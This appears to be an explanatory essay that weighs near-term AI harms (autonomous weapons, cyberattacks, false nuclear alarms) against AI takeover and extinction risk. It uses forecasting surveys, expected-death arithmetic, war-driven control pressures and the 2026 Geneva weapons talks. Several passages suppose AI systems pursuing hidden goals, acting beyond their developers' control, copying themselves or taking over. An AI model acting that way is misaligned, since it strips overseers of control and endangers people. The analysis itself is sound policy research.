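The Delphi study's 21% is 60 times the AI experts' estimate for a catastrophe by 2030 (0.35%) and 2,100 times the superforecasters' estimate (0.01%). Saeri and colleagues cite both of these lower estimates and point out that the tournament set its threshold at about 800 million deaths, while theirs was one million. Since 800 million is about a tenth of the people alive today, a war as deadly as the Second World War, which killed about 3% of the people then alive, would not have counted as a catastrophe in the tournament.

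Some of the difference comes from timing, since the tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some also comes from Saeri and colleagues reporting averages, which a few very worried people can pull up, while the tournament's organisers reported medians. If nine people say 1% and one says 80%, the median is 1% but the average is 8.9%. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), their median answer was 5% and their average was 16.2%. Estimates also depend heavily on who answers. People who came to an event on the subject at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% on a similar question before it began.

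In the tournament, the AI experts' estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. Few people changed their minds during the months of discussion, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The institute later brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

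The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares 38 of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts with what happened. Both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

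This is a weaker reason to trust the experts about extinction than it seems, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all subjects, and participants with better short-range forecasts were no more or less worried about the long run. Some of the sceptics' arguments also don't depend on how quickly AI improves, so a medal in mathematics doesn't answer them. For example, the sceptics doubted that an AI system would make the effort to kill millions of people in remote places.

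Faster progress should still raise the estimate of anyone whose low figure depended on AGI being far away. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Without that assumption, the same people had given a median of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI. The experts' figures were 6% with the assumption and 2% without it. Even when both groups assumed AGI, the experts' figure was six times the superforecasters', so most of their disagreement was about what AGI would do.

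### How near is the long run?

People call an AI takeover a long-run danger because they expect AI capable of attempting one to be a long way off. Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades, partly because they are about different things.

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
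| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI so good at programming that its developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it | Mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | The same | Mid-2030 |

The first two dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its full definition of AGI requires a system that is on sale, does better than the professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in each job, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The forecasters predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed. They gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100, and the dates in the table assume that it does. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance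 of it happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which is far from negligible even though the group's median date is 2050.

The last two dates come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI. They concern only one occupation, programming. The group uses "AGI" for a later stage, when AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and it expects AI that can do all the programming to speed up the research needed to get there. In its next update, the group reported slightly shorter timelines and said its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Someone who expects strict regulation would therefore expect later dates.

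Recent events have not clearly favoured either group. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open, so the panel was probably too cautious. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has been about 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025. A more basic problem, noted in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), is that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI.

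An invented example shows how much the date of AGI's arrival matters. Suppose there is no chance of extinction by AI before AGI arrives, and a 6% chance spread evenly over the following 20 years, or about 0.3% a year. If AGI arrives at the end of 2050, there is no risk before then. If it arrives at the end of 2030, the risk reaches about 1.8% by the end of 2036. The total risk is the same in both cases, but in the second, a child who starts school in 2026 would face part of it while still at school.

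If Kokotajlo is right, AI will take over programming within the five years that the Delphi panel considered, and the contrast between a near danger and a distant one becomes weaker. Some contrast may remain, because both definitions of AGI leave out physical work. An AI system might still need people to run factories and power stations for years after it had passed the test.

### Turning a total into a yearly chance

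A five-year forecast and a forecast to 2100 are easier to compare as yearly chances. If a disaster has the same chance *r* of happening every year, the chance of avoiding it for *T* years is (1 − *r*)ᵀ. A total risk of *P* therefore gives

*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*).

A 21% chance over five years is equivalent to a constant annual chance of 1 − 0.79^(1/5), or about 4.6%. The AI experts' 3% chance of extinction between late 2022 and the end of 2100 is equivalent to 1 − 0.97^(1/78), or about 0.04% a year. By this measure, the near catastrophe looks more than a hundred times as likely in any given year.

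*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple insurance model of the same kind, in which losses arrive at random at a constant average rate. A constant rate is a poor assumption here, though it may be reasonable for house fires in a large town, where next year will probably resemble this one. In 75 years, armies will have different weapons and defences, and the wars now being fought will have ended. At a constant 4.6% a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over that period would be 97%, which nobody on the Delphi panel predicted.

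The extinction figure is even less constant, as the experts' own answers for different years make clear.

| Period | Implied yearly chance of extinction by AI |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 to 2030 | 0.0025% |
| 2030 to 2050 | 0.054% |
| 2050 to 2100 | 0.039% |

The yearly chance rises more than twentyfold after 2030, presumably because the experts thought AI would not be capable enough before then. An average of 0.04% a year is about 16 times too high for the 2020s and somewhat too low for the two decades after. Someone who expected AGI much sooner would place the rise earlier.

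### Counting expected deaths

Analysts account for both the likelihood and the death toll of a disaster by multiplying its probability by the number of deaths it would cause. The result is the expected deaths. A 10% chance of 1,000 deaths and a certainty of 100 deaths both come to 100 expected deaths.

The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes a world population of 8.2 billion and combines answers from different people about different events. The two shares of a tenth are invented, because nobody has estimated them.

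| Danger | Chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near: every catastrophe in the Delphi study's 21% kills a million | 4.6% | 1 million | 46,000 |
| Near: only a tenth of the 21% does | 0.42% | 1 million | 4,200 |
| Near: military AI adds a tenth to the risk of nuclear catastrophe | 0.006% | 820 million | About 50,000 |
| Distant: AI experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.039% | 8.2 billion | 3.2 million |
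| Distant: superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.0049% | 8.2 billion | 400,000 |

Extinction causes more expected deaths than the near danger in every version. The first row counts purely financial disasters as if they killed a million people, which inflates the near danger. Even so, extinction leads to about 70 times as many expected deaths using the experts' figure, and about nine times as many using the superforecasters'.

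The third row starts from the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.5% chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030. If military AI made such a war even slightly more likely, the added risk could matter as much as all the smaller attacks in the first row. Someone worried about near dangers might therefore care more about a false alarm in a nuclear command centre than about drone swarms.

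If the comparison stops in 2030, the ranking depends instead on whether the AI experts or the superforecasters are right. The first row then gives 210,000 expected deaths over the five years. The AI experts' 0.02% chance of extinction by 2030 gives 1.6 million, while the superforecasters' 0.0001% gives 8,200.

A government still cannot decide where to spend its money from expected deaths alone, because it also needs to know how much the money would reduce each risk. If it could cut the Delphi study's 21% risk by one hundredth of its present size, it would avert 2,100 expected deaths, assuming a million deaths per catastrophe. The same proportional cut to the experts' 3% chance of extinction would avert about 2.5 million.

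But the two risks may not be equally easy to reduce. The Delphi panel thought pragmatic efforts could lower the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by nine percentage points, from 21% to 12%, though Saeri and colleagues warn that the size of this reduction may partly reflect the high starting estimate. A nine-point reduction would avert 90,000 expected deaths by 2030. To avert as many, work to prevent extinction would have to lower its probability by 0.0011 percentage points, for example from 3% to 2.9989%.

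If the near measures kept working until 2100, they would avert about 1.5 million expected deaths. To match that, the chance of extinction would have to fall by about 0.02 percentage points, which is 17 times larger than the first reduction. The work on extinction is the better choice only if researchers can achieve at least that much. Nobody can prove whether they can, because a change from 3% to 2.98% is too small to measure.

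How much others already spend on a risk matters too. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. But when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, they gave the largest share to AI. When they were asked after the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was spending anything on these risks, they gave the most to nuclear weapons. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was receiving too little money at the time.

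Moral views can also change the result. Many philosophers who study existential risk count the people who would never be born if humanity died out, which could multiply the harm of extinction enormously. Economists often give later harms less weight. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a death 50 years from now counts for a bit less than a quarter of a death today, which would narrow the gap in the table but not close it. A rate of 10% would reverse the gap, but it implies that a life in 2076 is worth less than a hundredth of a life now, which few people would accept.

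### Should such small numbers decide?

The calculation favours extinction so strongly because almost any probability multiplied by 8.2 billion gives a result that looks important. Bostrom made fun of this kind of reasoning in a 2009 dialogue, "Pascal's Mugging". In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to return with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly a lie, but the mugger can always offer a reward large enough to outweigh his doubt.

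Worrying about extinction by AI is not obviously the same mistake, because neither a 3% chance nor a 0.38% chance is tiny. Homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than either. The comparison fits better when the argument depends on a single project lowering the chance from 3% to 2.9989%. A project could also raise the chance by that much without anyone noticing.

One proposal is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. This defeats the mugger's argument, but it also rules out counting some useful work. Suppose 1,000 research teams each reduce the chance of extinction by one in ten million. Under that limit, each team's contribution would count for nothing, although together they would lower the chance by one in 10,000 and avert 820,000 expected deaths. Voting raises the same problem, because millions of votes together decide a national election even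 though a single vote almost never does.

A stronger objection is that nobody knows whether the probabilities are even roughly right. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed the public and found that the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. According to a comment under the institute's announcement, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than in percentages. An institute staff member replied that the size of the effect had surprised the researchers, but that the wording had probably affected the tournament's participants less.

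Even a much smaller effect, one that cut the experts' 3% by a factor of a thousand, would reduce the expected deaths from extinction by 2100 from about 246 million to 246,000. The near danger in the first row of the table would exceed that total within six years. Asking the experts in a different way could therefore reverse a calculation that seemed to put extinction ahead by a factor of 70, but nobody has tested whether it would.

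Carpenter and colleagues explain why better data will not easily solve this. To assign probabilities, analysts need a list of possible outcomes. Drug regulators have one, because doctors already know what liver damage looks like and can count the cases. For advanced AI, some of the most important events may be ones nobody has thought of. An estimate based only on past disasters would leave these out and probably be too low.

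The same objection applies to the 21%, which was presented as a summary of what experts believe, not a measured frequency. A government that ignores figures it does not trust is still guessing, because spending nothing on a risk amounts to guessing that it is small. It can look for measures that would be worth their cost at both 0.38% and 3%, since it can adopt those without deciding which group is right.

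Carpenter and colleagues propose making the guesses more specific. US insurers already have to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. For AI, one group would keep writing scenarios this detailed, and a separate group of insurance specialists would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. A scenario in which a government launches 100,000 autonomous drones from lorries outside a named city would be far easier to judge than "weapons and cyberattacks", and it would provide a separate estimate for armed robots.

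Finding people to make the estimates would be difficult. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on the subject thought useful estimates need experts who understand both the danger in question and how AI is developing, and that very few people do. They left open whether superforecasters could replace these experts on technical questions, such as how much a given model would help with one step of a cyberattack.

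## Does work on one danger help or hinder work on the other?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons and researchers who fear an AI takeover compete for some of the same donors, officials and engineers, and people in each group have complained that the other distracts from the more serious danger. But the two groups might also help each other, because governments that learn to control armed machines could be better prepared for more capable ones.

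### The complaints

In May 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A month later "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", an editorial in *Nature*, argued that such warnings drew attention away from harm AI was already doing and let technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. Opponents of autonomous weapons can make the same complaint, because ministers who spend all the time they have for AI on superintelligence will not hear about the drones over Zaporizhzhia.

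The Future of Life Institute's forum post, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, answers the opposite complaint. Its author had the strong impression that parts of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, doubted that autonomous weapons mattered much. One reason for the doubt is that calculations of expected deaths usually put extinction far ahead. Kyle Bogosian went further in a 2019 forum essay, *On AI Weapons*, concluding that these weapons were somewhat more likely to do good than harm, so campaigning against them was a poor use of effort.

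Both complaints assume that attention and money are more or less fixed, so one cause can grow only if the other shrinks. That could be true of a minister's time, but public concern about both dangers might grow at once.

### What the survey experiments found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so any systematic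 difference in the answers afterwards should come from what people had read.

The headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but did not measurably reduce their concern about present harms. Participants were much more worried about present harms to begin with, so that concern had room to fall.

An experiment like this can rule out a large distraction more easily than a small one. Suppose 900 people read each kind of headline, and about half of each group say they are very worried about present harms. Chance alone could produce a gap of four or five percentage points between two groups. The experiment would therefore detect a drop of ten points but would probably miss a drop of two, even though two points across a whole country is a lot of people.

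The bigger limitation is that the study measured worry, which isn't limited in the way money and time are. Someone who has just read about extinction can be more afraid of it and still be just as angry about a biased hiring program. But a foundation can't give the same million dollars to two causes, and a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on one subject can't use that morning for another. The participants also answered soon after reading a few headlines, whereas the complaint is about years of coverage, and the present harms in those headlines were not mainly about weapons.

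In a 2023 essay, Erich Grunewald checked whether interest in the present harms of AI had fallen once warnings of extinction became common. His measures included web searches, the online followings of people who work on those harms, and donations to their organisations. He found no sign of a fall. This evidence bears more directly on the complaint than opinions do, but it covers only a short period, and nobody knows how fast interest would have grown without the warnings.

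The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places special duties on makers of the most capable general models and exempts systems used only for military purposes. The exemption does not show that worry about extinction drew attention away from autonomous weapons, because defence is mostly a matter for the member states, which would have guarded that power anyway. To show that one cause had displaced the other, someone would have to find a grant that was moved from one to the other, or a diplomat who left the weapons talks to work on AI safety and was not replaced.

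Fear of the larger danger has helped a campaign about the nearer one in at least one case. In November 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued that weapons rules were urgent because AI systems were proving able to act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) quotes the statement. The argument has a technical gap, because the agents that broke into real networks that year were general models, while the drone that attacked Zaporizhzhia ran a narrow recognition program. But an army could put a general model in charge of weapons, and diplomats who had ignored warnings about propane tanks may have listened to the ICRC's warning.

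### How today's wars could make AI harder to control

The two dangers would be linked more directly if wars now under way made a later loss of control more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes how this might happen. It covers all wars except those between great powers, including civil wars, proxy wars, wars between smaller states, and wars between a great power and a smaller state, such as Russia's war in Ukraine. It cites a count of 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

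Such a war puts pressure on governments to use AI before they know whether they can control it. Suppose a country losing ground has two systems for directing its air defences. One needs six more months of testing, and the other is slightly more capable and could start next week. The ministry would probably wait in peacetime, but it might not with missiles arriving every night. But war also gives armies a reason to reject erratic systems, because soldiers want weapons that follow commands. Kempkey and colleagues think the outcome depends on how much speed and capability a government would have to give up for safety.

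A long war also kills, conscripts or drives away the officials who run a state. A government short of analysts and administrators could let AI systems sort its intelligence, coordinate its supplies and eventually make some of its decisions. Even if the AI is no more misaligned than before, a system with a hidden goal can do far more to pursue it with access to a country's intelligence and supplies than it could as a chatbot. Using the software would add less danger, and might even reduce it, if it helped the remaining officials do their jobs instead of replacing them.

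When an autonomous system goes wrong in a war, people may not be able to tell why. If a system that plans supply routes starts sending lorries to an odd place, the enemy may have hacked it, a damaged sensor may be giving it bad data, or it may be pursuing something its makers never intended. In peacetime, engineers could switch it off and find out, but in a war that may leave a brigade without ammunition. However, wars attract a lot of outside scrutiny, and AI monitoring tools could make strange behaviour easier to spot.

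Kempkey and colleagues offer all of this as a hypothesis. They estimate, in rough verbal terms, how smaller wars affect great-power war and terrorism, but they don't for loss of control because any numbers would be falsely precise. The hypothesis also depends on smaller states and armed groups getting very capable AI, perhaps through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

The war in Ukraine has pushed both armies towards machines that need less supervision, which supports the part of the argument about incentives, but it offers no evidence about misaligned AI. It is also unclear how much smaller wars add to these incentives. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons, and rivalry with China would give the Pentagon a reason to do that even if every smaller war ended. Smaller wars probably matter most because they let armies test new systems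 on a real enemy and leave some governments too weak to run their countries without AI.

They could also matter by drawing in the great powers, whose own war would create the same pressures on a much larger scale. Kempkey and colleagues break this route down into a product:

chance of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × share that draw in great powers on opposite sides × share of those that escalate × (1 − share that leaders defuse).

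A risk that has stayed low because leaders nearly always defuse crises can rise quickly if they become slightly worse at it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that great powers back opposite sides in 20% of smaller wars, 5% of those wars come close to direct fighting between the powers, and leaders defuse 95% of the crises. Each smaller war then has a 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0005 chance of becoming a great-power war, or one in 2,000. If faster weapons left leaders less time and they defused only 90%, the chance would double to one in 1,000. No proxy war turned into direct war between the superpowers during the Cold War, which Kempkey and colleagues attribute to management that at times only just worked. Leaders in those crises usually had hours to decide.

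### Weapons rules as a rehearsal for AGI

The Future of Life Institute's forum post makes the more hopeful argument that governments that learned to regulate autonomous weapons would gain experience, institutions and a precedent for regulating AGI. In both cases, a state that fears coming second may neglect safety, much of the work is secret, and people may be unable to predict or stop what the machines do. The danger also shifts from incompetence in early versions to competence in later ones. Bodies that deal with AI, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military questions because that makes agreement easier, so they get little practice with the rivalries that would matter most in a race to AGI.

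The post also presents autonomous weapons as the easiest area for military powers to cooperate on, because the public dislikes them, most AI researchers oppose an arms race in them, and no strong lobby was pushing for them when the post appeared. The last reason is much weaker now, because two armies rely on partly autonomous drones and an industry sells them.

Sceptics doubt that the practice would be useful, partly because autonomous weapons are hard to define. A treaty covering any weapon that can pick its own target would include naval mines and the guns that protect ships from missiles, while manufacturers could design around a narrower one. In its advocacy paper, the ICRC responds by aiming to prevent the use of only the most unacceptable weapons. According to Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026), these are above all weapons that are unpredictable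 and those that select and attack people directly. This is a useful lesson for AGI, because governments could spend even longer arguing over its definition. They might get further by regulating particular abilities, such as a system's ability to copy itself to other computers, than by trying to agree on what counts as general intelligence.

Verifying rules for autonomous drones would be poor preparation for verifying rules for AGI, because inspectors would have to learn a different job. The same drone can fly with or without a pilot, and an update can change it in minutes, so an inspection soon goes out of date. Training the most capable AI models takes huge data centres full of chips that come from a few factories, and inspectors could in principle find the data centres and count the chips. Rules for AGI might therefore be easier to check than rules for drones, at least while training remains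 so expensive.

Campaigning against weapons could also use up goodwill that researchers will need later. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone video with AI, and the company decided not to renew it. Later that year General Joseph Dunford, then the most senior US military officer, complained about technology companies that looked for business in China but did not want to work with the US military. If AI researchers one day have to persuade a defence ministry to delay an AGI project, its officials may be less willing to listen if they remember the researchers as opponents. But staying silent about weapons would not earn researchers much influence either, and arguing for limits does not always rule out cooperation. The ICRC has spent years doing so while working closely with the armies that use the weapons.

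### What happened in Geneva

In November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a review conference, which tested the rehearsal argument. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that in August the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC had called the meeting the clearest available path to binding rules. Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of the year.

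Under the convention, a decision passes only if no party objects, so one country can block what the other 127 want. This gives an advantage to governments that want no new rules, because they get their way if the talks collapse. The governments that wanted rules needed an agreement, which weakened their position. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, told journalists that these governments could not leave the table with empty hands.

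Most of the parties wanted a treaty. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reports in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states supported binding rules halfway through the week. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The United States suggested that any negotiations should take five years, and France sought a compromise mixing binding and voluntary rules, according to HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

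Russia did most of the blocking. On Monday it objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part, which pushed much of the week's work into closed informal meetings. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the wording of the text at each stage, but Løvold's judgement of the result is partisan because he works for Lex International, which wants a treaty.

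| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to spell out existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with both binding and non-binding elements |
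| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3:30 | Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument |

The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By then the delegates were working in a smaller room upstairs, because technicians had taken over the main hall to prepare for the opening of the world chess championship.

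It is hard to tell how much the United States relied on Russia to object. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. In *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an AFP report carried by HeadTopics, Meyer said "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Under a consensus rule, a government that dislikes a text can keep quiet as long as another is sure to reject it. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, and both ended up with a veto over the next stage.

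### Progress or delay?

News reports of the outcome conflicted. ABC Color reported that countries had agreed to open formal negotiations, which Russia had refused to do. The Associated Press, in a story on WFTV, described a softened agreement to extend discussions.

The case for progress starts with the expert group's task, which is now more demanding than it was under the group's previous instructions, from 2023. Under those instructions, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the experts were to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument. They now have to produce the instrument itself by a deadline. According to A News, they can also recommend that it become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding treaty was still open. Support has also grown, from 42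 countries that declared the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later.

The argument for seeing this as delay is that every obstacle remains. The experts must reach consensus, and so must the governments that receive their work in 2028, so Russia or the United States can refuse again at either stage. The final wording does not mention prohibitions, so a voluntary declaration repeating existing law would satisfy it. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states had agreed just to talk about the issue for the 14th year. With each year of talks, more armies come to depend on these weapons and so have a reason to keep them.

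The evidence fits delay better for now, because the task has changed but the leading military powers are no more willing than before to accept limits. That could change before 2028. The new instructions will have achieved something if the experts begin drafting specific prohibitions and Russia argues over what they cover. Another year spent deciding what kind of document to write would suggest that they have not.

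The result is discouraging for the rehearsal argument, though it is weaker evidence about AGI than it seems. Governments failed at what the forum post had called the easiest opportunity, so success at harder ones looks less likely. But they may have failed because they started too late. In 1995 the same convention banned blinding laser weapons, also by consensus, before any army relied on them. The comparison suggests that governments should agree on limits for AGI before any country has it.

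Governments also have different incentives to accept limits in the two cases. Giving up autonomous weapons means losing an advantage over enemies, but a government that decides not to build an AI system it can't control protects itself as well as others, and might want its rivals to do the same. It has that incentive only if its leaders believe the danger is real. A president who thinks AGI will be obedient and decisive has even more reason to refuse limits than Russia had in Geneva.

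Løvold concludes that states which want rules will have to pursue them outside the convention, as they did with landmines. After the convention produced only weak limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and they signed a ban in Ottawa the following year. States can also go to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, so no single state has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in one of its committees. That is more states than belong to the convention, though supporting a resolution commits a government to very little.

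A treaty without the main military powers can still do some good. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, but most other countries destroyed their stocks and the trade in mines nearly stopped. Members can also leave such a treaty, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did because they feared Russia. This route is much less promising for AGI. If only a few countries can build the most capable systems, a treaty that those countries refuse to sign would leave most of the danger in place. So campaigners could win a weapons treaty outside the convention and still learn little about how to bind the states that matter most for AGI.

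### Do the two camps have to be separate?

Several researchers think the quarrel comes from dividing the subject badly. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued that people working on present problems and people working on future ones need much of the same research, such as how to make AI systems reliable and understandable. They also expected rules and institutions created for today's systems to influence what governments could do later. This is a more general form of the rehearsal argument and has the same weakness, because inherited institutions can also constrain governments, as Geneva's consensus rule still does.

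In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone proposed dropping the labels "near-term" and "long-term." They pointed out that people who call an issue "long-term" may mean that it involves more advanced AI, that its effects come later, that it is less certain, or that it is more extreme. Three dangers described earlier show that these traits do not always go together.

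| Danger | AI it requires | When it could happen | Evidence | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drone attacks the wrong target | Existing | Already has | Documented cases | A few deaths per attack |
| An AI system passes on a false nuclear alarm | Existing | Any day | False alarms, but none known from AI | Hundreds of millions of deaths |
| AI takeover | Much more advanced | Disputed | Mostly arguments and laboratory tests | The end of human control, or of humanity |

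The nuclear alarm is too large and speculative for people who study documented harm, and people who work only on takeover may overlook it because it doesn't require superintelligence. The fourfold description makes this danger easier to see, but it doesn't show how a foundation should divide its money.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh questions the division between work on present harms and work on existential risk. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken societies over the years until they collapse from a shock they could once have survived. If she is right, work on present harms also addresses existential risk.

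Her argument depends on damage building up, but societies often recover between shocks. Suppose each crisis weakens a country's institutions by 10%. If they recover fully before the next one, there is no lasting harm. If they regain only half of what they lost, each crisis leaves them about 5% weaker, and ten crises take away about 40% of their strength. Nobody has measured the rate of recovery, and without that measurement almost any harm could count as a step towards extinction. For autonomous weapons, the most plausible lasting damage is to norms. A government that has grown used to machines choosing targets may find it easier to let them make further decisions.

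### Which measures serve both?

Whatever people think of the theories, some practical measures reduce both dangers and others reduce only one. The table sorts several measures by the effect they would have on each danger if they worked.

| Measure | Weapons and wars | Loss of control and takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Nets and guns against drones | Strong | Almost none |
| A ban on weapons that select and attack people | Strong | Weak: fewer armed machines for an AI system to seize |
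| A ban on weapons whose behaviour users can't predict | Strong | Moderate: armies would need better tests of AI |
| Human approval of robots' software updates | Strong against hackers and secret loyalties | Strong against a hostile AI |
| Regular drills without AI | Strong if jamming or hacking disables it | Strong: people keep the skills to take over again |
| More time for leaders to decide in a crisis | Strong | Moderate: less pressure to hand decisions to machines |
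| Limits on AI systems improving one another | Weak | Strong |

Most measures that reduce both dangers concern the connection between software and the things it controls. Checking robots' software updates, for example, protects against enemy hackers, disloyal engineers and hostile AI systems, so the owner does not have to decide which of them to fear. These measures don't require a treaty, and an army could begin next month purely out of self-interest.

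Kempkey and colleagues look for causes that the dangers share. Five conditions recur in their account of how smaller wars could lead to great-power war, terrorism or loss of control: poor information, shrinking time for decisions, great powers' fear of each other, the spread of AI capabilities, and the erosion of norms. Other things being equal, they would look for remedies there first.

A measure that reduces both dangers is not always the better choice. Suppose a government could spend the same money on a shared measure that reduces each danger by 1%, or on a specialised one that reduces the takeover danger by 5% and the danger from weapons not at all. The shared measure is better only if the danger from weapons is more than four times as large as the takeover danger. Someone who accepts the experts' figures for extinction would choose the specialised one. A shared measure is most attractive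 to a government that doesn't know which danger is larger, or whose members will never agree about it.

A few measures reduce one danger and increase the other. Training military AI to refuse unlawful orders protects civilians and parliaments, but it also produces weapons that can disobey. Limiting advanced AI development to a handful of closely watched companies might slow racing, and fewer armed groups would get dangerous models. But the limit would also put the exclusive access that makes a coup easier into fewer hands. Restricting open-weight models has the same problem for a country like Ukraine, which could lose the ability to run its own AI and have to rely on a foreign supplier that might cut it off during a war.
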